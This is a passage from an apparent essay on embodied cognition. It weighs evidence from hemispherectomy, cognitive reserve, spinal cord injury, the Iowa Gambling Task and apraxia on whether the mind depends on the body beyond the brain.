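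Children with hydranencephaly have lost almost all of both hemispheres, and fluid fills the space. Their scans can look much like those of extreme hydrocephalus, but these children are profoundly disabled, and it is often hard to tell whether they are aware of anything. In 1965 Lorber described a boy who seemed to have hydranencephaly but was apparently developing normally; he was later found to have extreme hydrocephalus. After he received a shunt, his right hemisphere expanded to fill its side of the skull, but his left did not, and his IQ was 66.

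Squashing the brain also harms it. *The relationship between ventricular dilatation, neuropathological and neurobehavioural changes in hydrocephalic rats* attributes some of the difficulties in hydrocephalus to damage to the nerve fibres around the ventricles. Few people have examined the high-scoring patients closely, so it is unclear how much damage they have. Darie and colleagues complained in *Abstracts from Hydrocephalus 2023* that objective data on the thinking of adults with long-standing enlarged ventricles were lacking.

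### Adults with one hemisphere

Hemispherectomy is better evidence, because the tissue really has gone. Some severe epilepsies begin in one damaged hemisphere and don't respond to drugs. A surgeon may then remove that hemisphere, or leave part of it in place but cut its connections to the rest of the brain. (Whether a disconnected hemisphere could have experiences of its own is a separate question.)

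*Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports on six people in their twenties and early thirties who had a hemisphere removed in childhood. The general population averages 100 on both measures in the table.

| Person | Hemisphere removed | Age at surgery | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual organisation |
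|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| 2 | Left | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| 3 | Left | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| 4 | Right | 11 years | 118 | 86 |
| 5 | Right | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| 6 | Right | 3 months | 91 | 72 |

Their verbal scores are normal or better, and average about 105. Their perceptual scores average 85, and all six scored lower on this measure than on the verbal one. Hemispherectomy usually leaves a person weak on one side of the body and blind in half of the visual field. This may explain some of the difference, since perceptual tests often include timed block-arranging tasks.

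Persons 2 and 3 are the most striking cases because they lost the left hemisphere, which usually handles language. But both had strokes around the time of birth, so their right hemispheres had probably handled language for years before the operation. An adult who loses the same tissue in a stroke often loses language too. The location of an ability in the brain can therefore depend on a person's history, which complicates localisation but gives no reason to think the mind extends beyond the brain.

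Kliemann and colleagues scanned the six patients at rest and compared their remaining hemispheres with single hemispheres from 1,482 healthy people. All six had the usual functionally connected networks, and the connections within each network were about as strong as in healthy people. The connections between networks were unusually strong. Four of the six scored above 95% of the healthy group on this measure, and a fifth patient scored above 90%.

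The extra communication between networks might help one hemisphere do the work of two. There is slight evidence against this, since the patients with the greatest difficulties tended to have the most unusual connections, but six people are too few to tell. The pattern isn't limited to people who had surgery in childhood. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found it in a high-functioning man who had one hemisphere surgically disconnected in middle age, after a stroke.

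Kliemann and colleagues chose people who were doing well. In another series, which *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* cites, only 5 of 24 adults were in paid work after the operation. Many had been severely delayed before it, and uncontrolled seizures would have done further damage, so the low number doesn't show that the surgery made them worse.

Nahm and colleagues think two things about these patients are hard to explain. One is how the remaining tissue could "know" that a language centre is missing and build another. The tissue doesn't need to know this, because a child who has lost the left hemisphere still hears people talk and tries to answer, and learning can strengthen whichever remaining connections help, as it does in any child.

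Patients also seem to keep their memories of their own lives. If each memory involves tissue on both sides of the brain, one side may be enough to bring it back. Nahm and colleagues correctly reply that no one has established this, but they also found no published study that looked specifically at what these patients remember of their pasts, so a patient who seems to remember as well as before may still have lost a good deal.

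### Cognitive reserve

Neurologists often see milder versions of the same puzzle. Two people can have similar damage from Alzheimer's disease, and one needs constant care while the other still does the household accounts. **Cognitive reserve** is whatever lets some people function better than others with the same amount of brain damage.

Researchers can't observe reserve directly, so they estimate it in two main ways. One is to use facts about people's lives that tend to go with it, such as years of education, the complexity of their jobs, or how well they can read irregular words like "yacht", a skill that often survives early dementia. The other is to compare a person's score with the score that their brain damage predicts:

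reserve = actual score − predicted score

Suppose people with a certain amount of shrinkage in the hippocampus average 20 points on a memory test. A woman with that amount who scores 26 has a reserve of 6 points. But those 6 points include the effects of everything the researcher didn't measure. She may have had a lucky day, or her brain may be healthier in some way that the scan didn't show.

One well-known example is a 73-year-old chess player who went to the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London. He used to plan seven moves ahead but could now manage only three or four. His family had noticed nothing wrong, and his scores on the hospital's tests were normal. He died of an unrelated illness less than three years later, and the autopsy showed advanced Alzheimer's disease.

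Drayson and Clark, in *Cognitive disability and embodied, extended minds*, call him John and write that his condition had not changed by the time he died, but his doctors reported that his scores fell. After two years he met the criteria for mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that leaves someone largely able to manage daily life. His normal scores at the start may also have been misleading. *Use of IQ-adjusted norms to predict progressive cognitive decline* (2004) found that none of 42 highly intelligent older people counted as impaired by the usual standards for their age, but 20 did when the researchers took IQ into account. John may have declined a long way from a very high starting point before any test could detect it. He still did far better than most people with that much disease in their brains.

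### Could some of the reserve be outside the brain?

Most researchers assume the explanation is neural. Education and demanding work might encourage the growth of new nerve cells and connections, so that a person can lose more of them before problems appear. Both might also make the brain better at switching to other networks when the usual ones fail.

Another possibility, suggested by Drayson and Clark, is that people with complicated jobs and busy social lives get used to relying on lists, calendars, colleagues and well-organised desks because they have a lot to keep track of. When their brains begin to fail, they could then rely more on these supports. Some people with Alzheimer's disease in St. Louis, for instance, managed alone in homes full of notes and labels. If Drayson and Clark are right, part of what researchers call reserve may be the habit of using outside things. That would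 still leave open whether those things are parts of the mind or only help it.

Reserve is associated with education and busy lives, which fits the proposal but also fits the neural explanations. Drayson and Clark admit that "there is no evidence that John was reliant on environmental scaffolding", meaning outside supports. They reply that such supports are easy to overlook, and that his damage may have shown up only in artificial conditions such as chess, where a player can't use notes. But he couldn't use notes in the hospital's tests either. If lists and calendars had been making up for serious memory loss, he should have done badly on those tests, and at first he didn't.

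Evidence from groups also suggests that some reserve remains without outside aids. Bennett and colleagues (2003) gave memory and thinking tests to Catholic nuns, priests and brothers and examined the brains of 130 of them after death. The same density of Alzheimer's plaques was associated with a smaller drop in scores among those with more education. Aids such as shopping lists can't help with these tests, but they could help with daily tasks, so they may explain some of the difference in how well people cope at home, which the tests don't measure.

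To find out, researchers could recruit people whose scans show equal brain damage but who have different amounts of education. Each person would try to remember a set of everyday errands, once with their usual aids and once without. These invented scores show the results we would expect under each explanation.

| Errands remembered (out of 20) | More education | Less education |
|---|---|---|
| With their usual aids | 16 | 10 |
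| Without aids, if the advantage is neural | 12 | 6 |
| Without aids, if the advantage comes from the aids | 6 | 6 |

Without the aids, the gap of six errands should remain if the advantage is neural and disappear if it comes from the aids. If the gap only shrank, that would suggest both explanations are partly right.

The researchers would have to record people's use of memory aids years before any symptoms, because people also start writing things down when their memory gets worse. They would also need to repeat the test without aids over several weeks. Someone who has relied on a diary for 40 years may do badly on the first day without it and then remember more than they thought they could.

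## Feeling and deciding when signals from the body are lost

A broken neck can cut off most of the signals between brain and body with little harm to the brain. Such injuries let researchers study the loss of these signals largely apart from the effects of brain damage. If the body is part of emotion or judgement, as the strong form of embodied cognition requires, people with these injuries should feel or decide differently.

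### James's theory of emotion

In 1884 the American psychologist William James proposed that fear is the perception of changes in the body as they happen. In his account, the sight of a bear directly sets off these changes, such as a pounding heart and running legs, whereas we usually suppose that the person feels afraid first and therefore runs. James asked his readers to imagine a strong emotion and then take away every bodily feeling in it. He thought only a cold judgement would remain, for example that the bear is dangerous.

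Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, objects that this doesn't explain why some events make us run and others don't. The brain must have classed the bear as a threat before the legs started moving. James could accept this and reply that classing something as a threat is not yet being afraid of it. The physiologist Walter Cannon raised an older objection. He removed the sympathetic nerves of cats, which prepare the body for emergencies, for example by speeding up the heart. The cats still behaved as if they were angry or afraid, but they couldn't report what they felt.

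Studies of people with spinal injuries can answer that question. A complete injury blocks the sensory signals that travel up the cord from below it and the brain's commands to many of the sympathetic nerves. The body therefore reacts less, and the brain receives less information about its reactions. Higher injuries disconnect more of the body from the brain. According to *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*, injuries at or above the sixth thoracic segment, at chest level, upset the balance of the nerves that regulate the heart and blood vessels. James's theory therefore predicts that emotions will weaken after a spinal injury, and most after a high one.

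After a broken neck, some signals from the body still reach the brain. The vagus nerve connects the internal organs to the brainstem without passing through the spinal cord, hormones travel in the blood, and the face has its own nerves.

### Asking people with spinal injuries

Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, interviewed 25 men with spinal cord injuries at five different levels. Half had been injured for 11 years or more. Each man recalled an emotional event from before his injury and a similar one from after it, and compared how the two had felt. Across the five levels of injury, their answers about fear follow the order James's theory predicts.

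| Level of injury | Fear much weaker | Fear somewhat weaker | Fear unchanged or stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper chest | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Lower chest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Lower back | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Base of the spine | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Twenty of the 25 also reported less anger, and 24 less sexual excitement. One man with a neck injury described his anger as "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Another, with a chest injury, was in a fishing boat when a log punctured the hull. He knew he was sinking and was afraid, but without the panic he would once have felt. These descriptions sound much like James's cold judgement. But 23 of the men had become more sentimental, and now wept or felt a lump in the throat at farewells and films. Tears and lumps in the throat occur above the injury, so James's theory can allow for them, but it doesn't explain why they increased.

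The study has serious weaknesses. The men were comparing their present feelings with memories up to 17 years old. Some thought they had simply matured, and one said he was more cautious because he could no longer look after himself in a fight. The study had no comparison group of people with other disabilities. Hohmann, who was himself paraplegic, had expected to find weaker emotions, and there is no sign that anyone else checked his scoring. Some of the men had told an earlier interviewer that little had changed, and they explained to Hohmann that they hadn't wanted a stranger to think them odd. He took this as a reason to trust his own interviews, but it also shows how much the answers depended on who was asking.

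The bottom row of the table is less informative than it looks, because all three men in it whose fear had grown talked about falling, and they walked with crutches or an artificial leg. The trend remains without those three men.

Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988) improved on the design by comparing people with spinal injuries to both other disabled people and people with no disability. Many of the injured participants still had strong emotions, and some felt fear more intensely than before. The researchers concluded that feeling one's own arousal may strengthen an emotion but isn't necessary for having one. Later papers classify the study's findings differently. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2005) lists it among studies that found weaker emotion after injury, while *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury* (Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues,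 2006) lists it among those that found no impairment.

Bermond and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, contradict Hohmann more directly, since their patients thought they had become more excitable overall. More recently, Pistoia and colleagues compared people with complete injuries to healthy people on two tasks. According to a commentary by Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), the injured group recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty assessing their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes. The interviews and ratings rule out the idea that emotion disappears when the spinal cord stops carrying signals, but they leave open whether it weakens.

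Nicotra and colleagues' own experiment relied less on self-reports. They scanned seven people with spinal cord damage, three of whom had complete injuries, and seven healthy people. Everyone looked at photographs of angry faces. One face came with a painful shock to the arm half the times it appeared, while another face of the same sex never did. Both groups learned which face went with the shock. When the healthy people saw this face, their hearts slowed and the blood vessels in their fingers narrowed, even when no shock followed. Only one patient's heart responded differently to the two faces, and no patient's blood vessels clearly did.

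Spinal injuries spare the vagus nerve, which slows the heart, so the cut in the cord can't be the whole explanation. The patients' brains also responded differently to the threat, with less activity in part of the frontal lobes and more in regions that deal with pain. The patients knew which face was dangerous, but their bodies barely prepared for it. The scans and heart rates don't measure how afraid they felt.

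### Somatic markers

The neurologist Antonio Damasio used the idea of bodily feedback to explain decisions as well as emotion. He had studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. One of them, known as Elliot, did well on tests of memory, attention and reasoning after a brain tumour, but kept choosing unsuitable friends and business partners. Such patients also showed little emotion in situations where most people would. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, Damasio (1996) proposed that this lack of emotion caused their bad decisions.

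On Damasio's account, a woman who once lent money to a friend, lost it and felt sick for weeks keeps a record in her ventromedial cortex that links this kind of deal with that state of the body. When another friend asks for a loan, she remembers the facts, and the link triggers the amygdala and other regions that act on the body. Her stomach tightens. The areas of her brain that sense the body register the change, and the resulting signal, the somatic marker, marks the thought of lending as bad. She may notice a gut feeling, or the marker may influence her unconsciously. Either way, she quickly drops the option and has fewer left to reason about.

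Damasio calls this route the body loop. In a shortcut he calls the **"as-if" loop**, the signal skips the stomach and goes straight to the body-sensing areas, which take on the pattern they would have had if the stomach had tightened. He suspects that the body loop came first in evolution and in each person's development, but that adults may use it less than the shortcut.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

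Damasio's group tested the hypothesis with a card game. The player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Each card wins a fixed sum, but some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the player how the decks differ.

| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
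| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The decks that pay more on each card lose money in the long run. In deck A, for example, ten cards win $1,000, but the penalties of $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 add up to $1,250.

Forty-four healthy people tried all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. Six people with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. In another experiment, the researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Healthy players began to sweat in the seconds before taking a card from a bad deck. The patients didn't, although they sweated normally after losing money. Damasio interpreted the early sweating as a sign that the marker was working.

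These results are not yet evidence that judgement needs the body. The patients' sweat glands and the nerves that supply them worked. The patients had lost a piece of brain, and that piece might do something else that the game requires.

The early sweating was most impressive when it seemed to come before any knowledge of the game. In 1997 the Iowa group stopped the players every ten cards and asked them what they knew. Healthy players seemed to favour the good decks before they could say which ones were good. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions had been too vague. They had 20 students play with the old questions and 20 with much more specific ones. Players in the second group rated each deck and estimated what it won, how often it lost and how much. From these answers the researchers worked out what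 each player should expect from a deck:

expected result per card = win − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

A player who thought that deck A won $100 per card and lost an average of $250 on half the cards should expect 100 − 0.5 × 250 = −$25 per card, which is the deck's true average. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain their choices, and knowledge of the better decks was more common than good play. Conscious knowledge could therefore have caused both the choices and the sweating, though Maia and McClelland note that they haven't shown that it did.

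They also suggested that the patients may have failed because they found it hard to give up a choice that had been paying off. The bad decks look best at first, since deck B pays out $100 a card until about the ninth card, when it takes away $1,250. Fellows and Farah tested this explanation by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer had an early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as anyone else.

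Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their hypothesis was about whether an emotional signal helps people act on what they know, and had never depended on players being ignorant. Several of their patients had worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them, and still showed no early sweating. If knowledge causes the sweating, they argued, these patients should have sweated too. This is a good objection, but Maia and McClelland had already suggested that the lesion may separate knowledge from both action and the body's responses. Bechara and colleagues also argued that the signal to stop choosing a deck is itself a somatic marker. That makes the hypothesis compatible with the results from the rearranged cards, but it also means that almost anything that changes a person's mind counts as a marker.

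### Gambling without bodily feedback

A better test is to give the game to people whose frontal lobes are intact but whose brains receive fewer signals from the body. North and O'Carroll (2001), in *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, gave it to 20 people with complete spinal cord injuries low in the neck and 20 healthy people of similar age, sex and education. The two groups did not differ significantly in which decks they chose or how much money they ended up with. North and O'Carroll point out that the vagus nerve and hormones might carry the markers instead of the spinal cord.

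Pure autonomic failure blocks more of these routes. In this rare disease, which usually begins in middle age or later, the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate. Bodily arousal is largely absent, so the brain has little to sense. Heims and colleagues (2004), in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses*, found that people with the disease had no trouble with the gambling task, recognising emotional faces or working out what other people were thinking. According to Dunn and colleagues, the six patients who did the gambling task chose better than the comparison group, so the small sample can't explain the lack of impairment. The patients did worse on only one test, which involved attributing emotions and may depend more on subjective feeling.

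This is strong evidence that good play does not depend on the sweating response that the Iowa group measured, or on feeling one's heart race. A patient known as RMB, who had damage to the middle of the left frontal lobe, showed the opposite pattern, playing badly despite normal bodily reactions to emotional pictures. Together the cases come close to a double dissociation between bodily arousal and success at the game, although reactions to pictures may not predict reactions to cards well.

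Two results point weakly the other way. Twenty people with peripheral neuropathy, a nerve disease that reduces sensation from the body, played the game slightly worse than healthy people, but the Iowa group had published this only as a conference abstract when Dunn and colleagues wrote their review. In another study, people with epilepsy played once while an implanted device stimulated the vagus nerve and once without it. They improved more during the game with stimulation, but did no better overall.

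### Paralysis and the loss of touch

In locked-in syndrome, damage to the front of the brainstem, usually from a stroke, blocks the brain's commands to nearly all the muscles. Most patients can still blink and move their eyes up and down. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby composed a memoir in this state by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. Schnakers and colleagues (2008) adapted standard tests so that patients could answer with their eyes. Patients with damage only to the brainstem generally had normal memory, attention and language, and difficulties were more common in those with further brain damage.

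Locked-in people therefore don't need to move to think, though writing a sentence may take them several minutes. Their emotions are harder to interpret. In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), Damasio wrote that they seem to suffer less terror than an observer would expect, and suggested this was because their bodies can no longer act out the emotion. It may also be because people adapt to terrible circumstances. When Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people who had been locked in for some time, 47 of the 65 whose answers they analysed said they were happy, though unhappy people may have been less likely to reply. Many locked-in people can still feel their bodies, and their hearts can still race, so their condition is better evidence about whether emotion needs movement than about whether it needs bodily sensation.

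Ian Waterman, a British butcher, was 19 in 1971 when an infection led to the destruction of the nerve fibres that carry touch and the sense of limb position from below his neck. His muscles still worked, but at first he couldn't control them, because he didn't know where his arms and legs were unless he looked. He taught himself to sit, stand and eventually walk by planning each movement and watching himself carry it out, so he fell over if the lights went out. The neurologist Jonathan Cole tells his story in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991).

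Waterman's reasoning, memory and speech survived, and he went on to hold an office job, but ordinary movement now took thought. Most people can plan a holiday while they walk to the shops, whereas Waterman had to concentrate on walking. The sense of limb position evidently supports thinking in a valuable way, by freeing attention for other things. His case gives no reason to regard that sense as part of the planning itself, since he could still plan a holiday sitting down. His case is also not a good test of James's theory, because he kept the thinner nerve fibres, which carry pain, temperature and much of the information from the internal organs.

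### Signals from inside the body

Patients like these have usually had years to adjust, whereas experiments can suddenly change a bodily signal in otherwise normal animals. Hsueh and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, altered the heart muscle of mice so that it contracted in response to light, then used flashes to raise the heart rate. The mice became more cautious, spending less time in the exposed parts of a maze and being less willing to seek water when they might get a shock. The faster heart rate made little difference when there was no danger. Its effect also shrank when the researchers silenced part of the insula, a brain region that receives signals from the internal organs.

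*Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* reports that when mice freeze at a sound they associate with a shock, their slow breathing drives a rhythm in the front of the brain. This rhythm helps keep the mice frozen, but other processes start the freezing. Something similar may be true of people. Hohmann's patients with injuries in the lower back mostly said that fear was as strong as ever but passed sooner. One had a tyre burst on a mountain road and was calm as soon as he knew he was safe, whereas before his injury he would have needed two or three hours. The comparison is speculative, since an injury that low has little effect on breathing. But perhaps bodily feedback does more to prolong an emotion than to start it. If so, studies that measure only the strength of a feeling could easily miss the effect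 of that feedback.

The mouse experiments are better evidence than the spinal interviews that the body influences emotion, but they don't show that the body is part of emotion. A loud noise can also make a mouse cautious, and no one thinks the noise is part of its fear.

### What the "as-if" loop concedes

Damasio can explain why people with spinal injuries or autonomic failure gamble well by supposing that they rely on the "as-if" loop. Heims and colleagues themselves suggest something similar. Their patients fell ill late in life, after their brains had had decades to learn how the body responds.

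Dunn and colleagues complain that such explanations make the hypothesis very hard to disprove, because researchers would need someone who had lost every route from the body to the brain and couldn't use the "as-if" loop either. Even so, the evidence fits the hypothesis poorly. Bechara has proposed that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the "as-if" loop when they are predictable. Outcomes are uncertain at the start of the gambling task, so people without bodily feedback should have trouble with it, but they don't. Brain scans of people with autonomic failure also show less tissue in the insula and the cingulate cortex, which represent the state of the body, so their "as-if" loop should, if anything, be weaker than other people's.

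Even if the "as-if" loop explanation is right, it would save the claim that emotional signals guide decisions only by removing the body from the process. When the loop runs, one part of the brain acts on another, and the rest of the body is not involved. Damasio accepts this, since he counts a marker as somatic even if it arises only in the brain's representation of the body. A supporter of the brain-bound view can also accept all of this. The explanation supports only weak embodied cognition, which requires only that the brain's body-sensing systems take part.

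The brain probably had to learn this loop from a real body, as supporters of the strong view might argue, but that does not make the body part of the loop's later activity. A pianist can imagine playing a sonata years after selling the piano she learned it on, and the piano is not part of her imagining.

Defenders of the strong view have a better reply: healthy people may use the body for something that patients have learned to do without it. When a surgeon removes one kidney, the other takes over, but both cleaned the blood before the operation. Similarly, the patients' success shows that people can make good decisions without much bodily feedback, but not that the body plays no part in ordinary decisions. Defenders of the strong view still have to show that it does play a part, and the gambling results don't show this for decisions. The question is more open for feelings, whose strength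 and duration may well depend on the body.

Dunn and colleagues suggest testing people soon after a spinal injury, before the brain has had time to adapt to the loss of bodily feedback. They also suggest scanning long-term patients while they play, to see whether the areas that would run the "as-if" loop are active. The early tests would be hard to interpret, because someone who has just broken their neck is likely to be in pain, on strong drugs and grieving. Temporarily blocking bodily feedback in healthy volunteers would avoid those problems, but no drug could safely block signals from the heart, gut, muscles and hormones all at once.

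## Whether understanding an action requires being able to perform it

In Damasio's "as-if" loop, the brain's body-sensing areas work without input from the rest of the body. Some psychologists suggest that the brain's movement areas play a similar role in understanding. On this view, when someone reads the word "kick", the brain reactivates some of the areas that would control a real kick, although the leg stays still. In the strong version of the theory, this **motor simulation** is part of understanding the word, and knowing what a hammer is partly means reactivating the brain's instructions for swinging one.

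The theory doesn't place any thinking in the leg or the hand. Someone who loses a leg still has a brain that learned to control it, and so could still simulate a kick. Even the strong version is therefore a form of weak embodied cognition, and a supporter of the brain-bound view can accept it. It would still change our picture of how the brain works, because understanding an action would no longer be separate from controlling one.

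### What each theory predicts

*Preserved tool knowledge in the context of impaired action knowledge* (Garcea, Dombovy and Mahon, 2013) traces the theory to Allport's 1985 proposal that the brain cells that register an object's features when we see or handle it also make up our concept of it. If naming a picture of a hammer requires retrieving how to use one, people who lose that knowledge should also have trouble knowing what a hammer is.

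Others make the weaker claim that movement systems might make understanding faster or richer without being necessary for it. In 2008 Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza proposed that concepts are abstract (they don't consist of sensations or movements) but are connected to the sensory and movement systems. Activity can then spread from the concept of a hammer to the movement areas, just as it spreads to the sound of the word "hammer".

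| Role of the movement systems | What should happen to someone who loses them |
|---|---|
| Part of understanding | They understand actions and tools less well |
| A help to understanding | They still understand, but more slowly, or less well when the task is hard |
| A by-product of understanding | They understand as well as before |

Mahon and Caramazza's account is compatible with either of the last two rows, since they allow movement information a supporting role.

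The first prediction is imprecise because knowing what a hammer is includes knowing its shape and purpose as well as how to swing it. If knowing how to swing it is only one part of the concept, someone who has lost that knowledge might still recognise a hammer by its shape. The strong theory can be tested only if its supporters say which tasks need simulation. Many have said that naming tools and recognising other people's actions do.

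### Movement areas in brain scans

When healthy people read words such as "chew", "grasp" and "kick", scans show activity in or near the areas that control the face, arm and leg. This result made the theory popular, but it is consistent with all three rows of the table. The word "lemon" can make a person's mouth water, yet someone whose salivary glands have stopped working still knows what a lemon is. Activity in the leg area might likewise be a consequence of having understood "kick".

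The timing of activity in the brain's movement areas doesn't settle the question either. In some recordings, these areas respond about a fifth of a second after a word appears, roughly when the brain is identifying the word. That makes it less likely that the activity starts only after the word has been understood, but two processes can overlap in time without one being part of the other.

Researchers can also interfere with the movement areas by sending magnetic pulses through the scalp. In 2005 Pulvermüller and colleagues found that pulses over the hand and foot areas selectively affected how people processed words for hand and foot actions. Changing brain activity in this way gives better evidence than only observing it. But a pulse can also affect distant regions connected to its target, including visual ones, and later results have been inconsistent. Even a reliable effect might show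 only that movement areas help people understand action words, not that they are necessary.

### Apraxia and knowledge of tools

A person with **apraxia** has lost the ability to carry out learned, skilled movements for reasons other than weakness or loss of sensation. They may be strong enough to lift a hammer but unable to show how to use it.

Garcea and colleagues tested AA, a 47-year-old man, a year after a stroke had damaged large parts of his left frontal and parietal lobes. His right arm was paralysed, so he and six healthy men did the movement tests with their left hands. AA could salute and wave goodbye normally. When he mimed using a tool, he usually had the right action in mind but put his hand and fingers in the wrong positions, scoring 76% for positioning. Yet he named pictures of tools as well as healthy people did, including tools he could not mime properly. He was also about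 as good as they were at choosing which of two tools had the same purpose as a third, getting 13 out of 15 right.

This counts against the claim that naming a tool requires simulating its use, but AA's knowledge of tools was not intact. He could name only one of six tools from spoken definitions. He also got only 11 of 15 multiple-choice questions right about what tools are for, such as whether a hammer is for office work, cooking or building, while the healthy men got all of them right. Trouble with language may explain some of his errors, since he also did badly with definitions of animals and musical instruments.

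His knowledge of actions was much worse. He named only 36 of 100 pictured actions and, despite repeated reminders, kept naming the object instead, such as "spray bottle" for a picture of someone squirting. When he had to pick the two most similar verbs out of three, he did no better than chance. AA's case is therefore evidence against the strong theory for words like "hammer" but not for words like "squirt", since he had trouble both performing actions and understanding them. Garcea and colleagues accept that knowledge of actions may rely partly on simulation, but they also note that a single stroke can cause both problems separately.

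A patient known as J.R. is a clearer case. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) summarises a study that followed him for three years as a disease shrank the movement areas on both sides of his brain. He found it increasingly hard to perform actions, but he still recognised other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people did. If recognition had depended on the shrinking areas, it should have declined along with his movements.

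However, a patient who is reported to perform "as well as healthy people" may still have a deficit. According to Vannuscorps and Caramazza, the usual statistical test for comparing one patient with a small healthy group has only about a 60% chance of detecting a fairly large deficit. It would often miss a smaller one.

### Knowing how to use scissors without being able to show it

Knowing what scissors are for is different from knowing how to move them. The first might not need the brain's movement areas, but the second seems more likely to. Valério, Santana and colleagues (2021) tested this with two patients in *Knowing how to do it or doing it?*. FP was a businessman with a degenerative disease that mainly affected his language, and LS was a woman with damage to her left frontal and parietal lobes after tumour surgery.

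To test knowledge of movement, the researchers gave participants three words and asked which was the odd one out. With "typewriter", "piano" and "stove", the answer is "stove", because people tap the other two with their fingertips. In a second version, the odd one out was the object with a different purpose.

| | FP | LS | Ten healthy people (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miming the use of a tool | 26% | 84% | 89% |
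| Using the real tool | 76% | 100% | 96% |
| Judging how things are handled | 86% | 38% | 80% |
| Judging what things are for | 81% | 100% | 87% |

FP explained that "scissors have two holes" for the fingers and that one opens and closes them. When he tried to mime this, he opened and closed his thumb and index finger as if he were holding tweezers. He knew how people handle scissors but couldn't produce the movement.

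FP, who could judge but couldn't mime, challenges the strong theory that understanding needs the systems for movement. LS, who could mime but couldn't judge, is compatible with the theory, because understanding might need something else as well. LS's scores complete a double dissociation, so FP probably didn't fail at miming just because it is the harder task. The evidence from LS is weak, though, because she answered only 13 questions about handling and the difference between her two abilities barely reached the usual standard of statistical significance.

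A defender of the strong theory can reply that FP's trouble began at a late stage in producing a movement. Miming requires retrieving a plan for the movement and then turning it into commands for particular muscles. If the disease had spared the plans and disrupted only the second step, FP could still have simulated using scissors. He did much better with a real tool in his hand, which suggests that he had kept much of the relevant knowledge. He might also have learned facts about scissors in words, which a person can recite without simulating anything.

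### Larger groups of patients

In groups of patients, difficulty performing actions and difficulty recognising them tend to go together. A 2005 study of 44 people with left-hemisphere strokes found a strong relationship between the two, and Negri and colleagues found one among 37 patients in 2007. But six of those 37 recognised mimed actions normally despite being bad at using tools. We would expect this kind of correlation if the two abilities share some brain areas, or if they depend on areas that strokes often damage together.

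In *Shared and Distinct Neuroanatomic Regions Critical for Tool-related Action Production and Recognition*, Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum (2015) tried to separate these possibilities by testing 131 people who had had left-hemisphere strokes. Each person mimed using tools and tried to recognise mimes. The researchers looked for people who were worse at one task than their score on the other would predict. For instance, if patients who recognise 70% of the mimes usually perform 60% correctly, someone who recognises 70% but performs only 30% correctly has a disproportionate problem with performing. The researchers then mapped which lesions were associated with each problem.

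People with damage to the main movement and touch areas, or to the lower part of the parietal lobe, had disproportionate trouble performing actions compared with understanding them. The opposite pattern was rarer and was associated with damage further back, where the temporal and occipital lobes meet. Damage to the back of the middle temporal gyrus, a fold on the side of the brain, impaired both abilities.

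The shared region gives some support to the idea that doing and understanding overlap, but it isn't one of the areas that simulation theorists had emphasised. Those were mostly the human counterparts of the regions where monkeys have mirror neurons, cells that respond both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so. Most of the areas that mattered in these patients were outside those regions. The shared region may store knowledge about actions that both tasks use, which is different from recognising an action by mentally rehearsing it.

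Strokes often damage a large area, so other researchers tested 20 people with tumours in or close to the strips of brain that control movement and register touch, in the week before surgery. One task was to say whether rotated drawings of hands showed a left or a right hand. Nine of the 19 patients who tried it scored below the normal range. The patients did much better with verbs. Eighteen of the 20 named pictured actions normally, and the other two scored just below the cut-off. Only one person did badly at choosing which verb goes with another, such as whether "typing" or "stirring" goes with "writing".

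The researchers concluded that the movement areas contribute to imagining movements but are not necessary for understanding verbs. The conclusion about verbs is reasonable, but the tumours hadn't destroyed the movement areas in most of these patients, because those areas were still active when the patients moved their hands. The conclusion about imagining movements depends on whether people solve the hand task by imagining their own hands turning. The main sign that they do is their greater difficulty judging hands in positions that would be awkward to reach. But Vannuscorps, Pillon and Andres (2012), in *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, note that people with impaired movement show this effect too.

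### When movement and understanding decline together

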